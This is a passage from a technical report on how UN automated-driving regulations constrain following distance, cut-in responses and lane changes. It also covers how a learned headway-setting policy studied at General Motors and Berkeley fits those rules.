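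This rule resembles the one by Althoff and colleagues but has no fixed clearing time. It also conflicts with some of the reactions to the earlier 15 m cut-in. The headway barrier with $\alpha$ = 0.5 would brake far too harshly, while the Ford shield would leave the policy to restore the distance. A barrier with $\alpha$ = 0.1 is closer to what the regulation describes.

For collisions, the regulation is more exact. The system must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in and holds its speed if the time to collision satisfies

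$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. The measurement takes place when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before that. Multiplying both sides by the closing speed turns the condition into a distance. It equals the distance a car needs if it waits 0.35 s and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match.

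| Closing speed | Time to collision above which the car must avoid a crash | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40 m |

A policy that decides once per second, like those in the truck and Ford systems, is too slow for this test on its own. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap could shrink by 5 m before the next decision, and the car may have only 3.8 m, so a faster system has to apply the brakes. The car must also brake hard enough. Zhang and colleagues limited their car's braking to 1.5 m/s², at which removing a closing speed of 5 m/s takes 8.3 m even without any delay.

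The test covers many severe cut-ins. In the Shanghai research, about a fifth of cut-ins had a time to collision below 1.5 s. A cut-in at exactly 1.5 s falls within the duty if the closing speed is below 13.8 m/s (50 km/h). But the formula assumes that the new leader does not brake. If that vehicle cuts in too close and then brakes hard, neither specific duty applies, and the car has only a general duty to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

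### The vehicle behind during a lane change

Many of the rewards described earlier ignore the vehicle behind, but the United Nations rules limit how much a lane change may disturb it. An ordinary lane change must not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3 m/s², or bring the two vehicles closer than the distance the automated car travels in 1 s. The calculation allows the approaching driver 0.4 s before braking, or 1.4 s if the automated car did not have that vehicle fully in view for 1 s beforehand.

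For example, if the automated car drives at 25 m/s and a car in the target lane approaches at 35 m/s, the required gap behind is

$$10 \times 0.4 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 3} + 25 \times 1 \approx 46\ \text{m}$$

With the longer delay, the required distance is 56 m. The limits are looser when the system has to bring the car to safety because something has failed or the driver is unresponsive. A move towards a slower lane then needs only 26 m, provided the driver behind has enough warning.

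If the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the rules also require the system to assume that one is approaching from just beyond sensor range, at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car travelling at 25 m/s must therefore be able to detect vehicles up to about 96 m behind it before it may change lanes.

Before crossing the lane marking, the system must also predict that the space will stay free throughout the manoeuvre and that no car will move into it, even from two lanes over, which is the danger in the earlier example of an abandoned lane change. If the car has to return to its original lane, it must do so only "if traffic conditions allow it", and the rule does not require the system to reserve room for the return.

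### Whether a good average is enough

The rules for automated lane keeping require a minimum distance whenever the car is moving behind another vehicle at up to 60 km/h, so a good average headway does not satisfy them. The exception covers only temporary disruptions, such as cut-ins and braking leaders. A policy that drives at half the required headway for 2% of the time breaks the rule during that time, however much room it leaves otherwise. Closing in on a slower leader in case the next lane opens, as in the Ford reward calculation, would also be a violation. A limit on average cost is therefore the wrong target for a designer who has to meet this regulation, unless the limit is so low that violations practically disappear.

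To get approval, manufacturers must demonstrate compliance through an inspection of their safety approach and tests on tracks and public roads. These tests still cover only a sample of driving, so they have the same statistical limits as the simulated drives in the last section.

The distance rules are the same whether a learned policy, a conventional controller or a combination of the two keeps the distance. The manufacturer must explain the system's basic design in its application to the approval authority, but outsiders may not learn how the system divides this task between learned and conventional components.

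The international standard for adaptive cruise control is ISO 15622. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* derived a logical rule from a cruise control standard. Like the lane-keeping regulation, the rule sets a limit that applies at every step, but it has no exception for vehicles that cut in.

### The new rules for driverless systems

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It will be UN Regulation No. 185. UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

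The new regulation takes a different approach from the lane-keeping rules. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said it relies more on a "safety case" and on monitoring vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles already combine this kind of documentation with performance requirements and tests.

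UN News describes two requirements that bear on following distance. The first is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This does not set a single headway, because the drivers Loulizi and colleagues studied differed so much that a car following at 1 s would match some of them. A manufacturer might also use crash rates to argue that its system meets the requirement, but these are averages and can hide short periods of tailgating.

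Second, manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. Where national law sets a minimum following distance, this requirement should be harder to meet by keeping a good distance only on average. The minimum then depends on the country, as it does for lane keeping above 60 km/h.

National differences may grow. The UN has drawn up a parallel global technical regulation for countries that use a different approval system, including the United States. Each country decides whether to adopt all, part or none of it, as the US road safety agency, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). China's representative described national rules with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Guidance on how authorities should interpret both UN texts is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs'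 *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date.

### A learned policy that sets the headway

A learned policy can also set the headway while an existing cruise controller maintains it. *Cooperative Cruising* (Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, developed at General Motors with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to reduce congestion where a road merges into a highway.

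The policy runs centrally instead of in each car. Every 2.5 s it receives the average speed and traffic density on 21 road segments, each about 100 m long. It sends a desired headway between 1.5 s and 6 s to the automated vehicles on two segments before the merge. Those vehicles' adaptive cruise controllers then adjust the gap. The default headway is 1.5 s, so the policy can only lengthen it.

The reward contains no penalty for short headways or collisions. It measures only how far vehicles fall below the speed limit:

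$$r_t = \frac{1}{C} \sum_i \frac{v_i - v_{\text{free}}}{v_{\text{free}}}\,\Delta t$$

Here $v_i$ is the speed of vehicle $i$, $v_{\text{free}}$ is the speed limit at its position, $\Delta t$ is the length of the time step, and $C$ scales the total. Vehicles waiting to enter the simulated road count as standing still, so the policy cannot raise its reward by keeping traffic out.

The policy in this system cannot choose a short headway. With the same reward, a policy that controlled acceleration directly would have no explicit incentive to keep its distance. The truck policy by Pathare and colleagues is similarly limited, and the shortest headway it can choose is 1 s.

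Because the reward covers all the traffic, the policy also has a reason to leave longer gaps, which let vehicles merge without forcing others to brake. A car with a headway penalty may instead learn to close its gap so that nobody can enter. At the speed limit of 31.3 m/s, a headway of 1.5 s is a gap of 47 m and one of 6 s is 188 m. If every vehicle held 6 s at that speed, fewer than 600 vehicles per hour could pass in each lane, a third of the inflow in the tests. The policy therefore has to open gaps without delaying the traffic behind for too long.

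Veksler and colleagues tested the system on a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, with 30 runs for each setting. Average speed rose most when all vehicles were automated, by 7% on the four-lane highway and 13% in a simpler single-lane version, compared with simulated human traffic. The best fixed headway also helped in the single-lane version, but on the four-lane highway it improved traffic only when few or all of the vehicles were automated.

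The evidence on safety is much weaker. Veksler and colleagues state that commercial cruise controllers consistently maintain a safe distance, but they did not test one. Their simulated vehicles used the IDM car-following formula with an adjustable headway, so the lack of crashes in their experiments mainly reflects how that formula behaves in the simulator. They say the system still needs testing on real roads. Similar traffic sensors worked in an open-road experiment with 100 vehicles, but that experiment did not test this policy.

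The 1.5 s minimum also applies only to the headway the policy requests. A merging vehicle can shorten the actual headway, and even 1.5 s is about half of what the earlier emergency-braking example requires at 31.3 m/s. The whole system's safety therefore depends on how quickly the cruise controller reacts and how hard it can brake, which the learned policy does not control.
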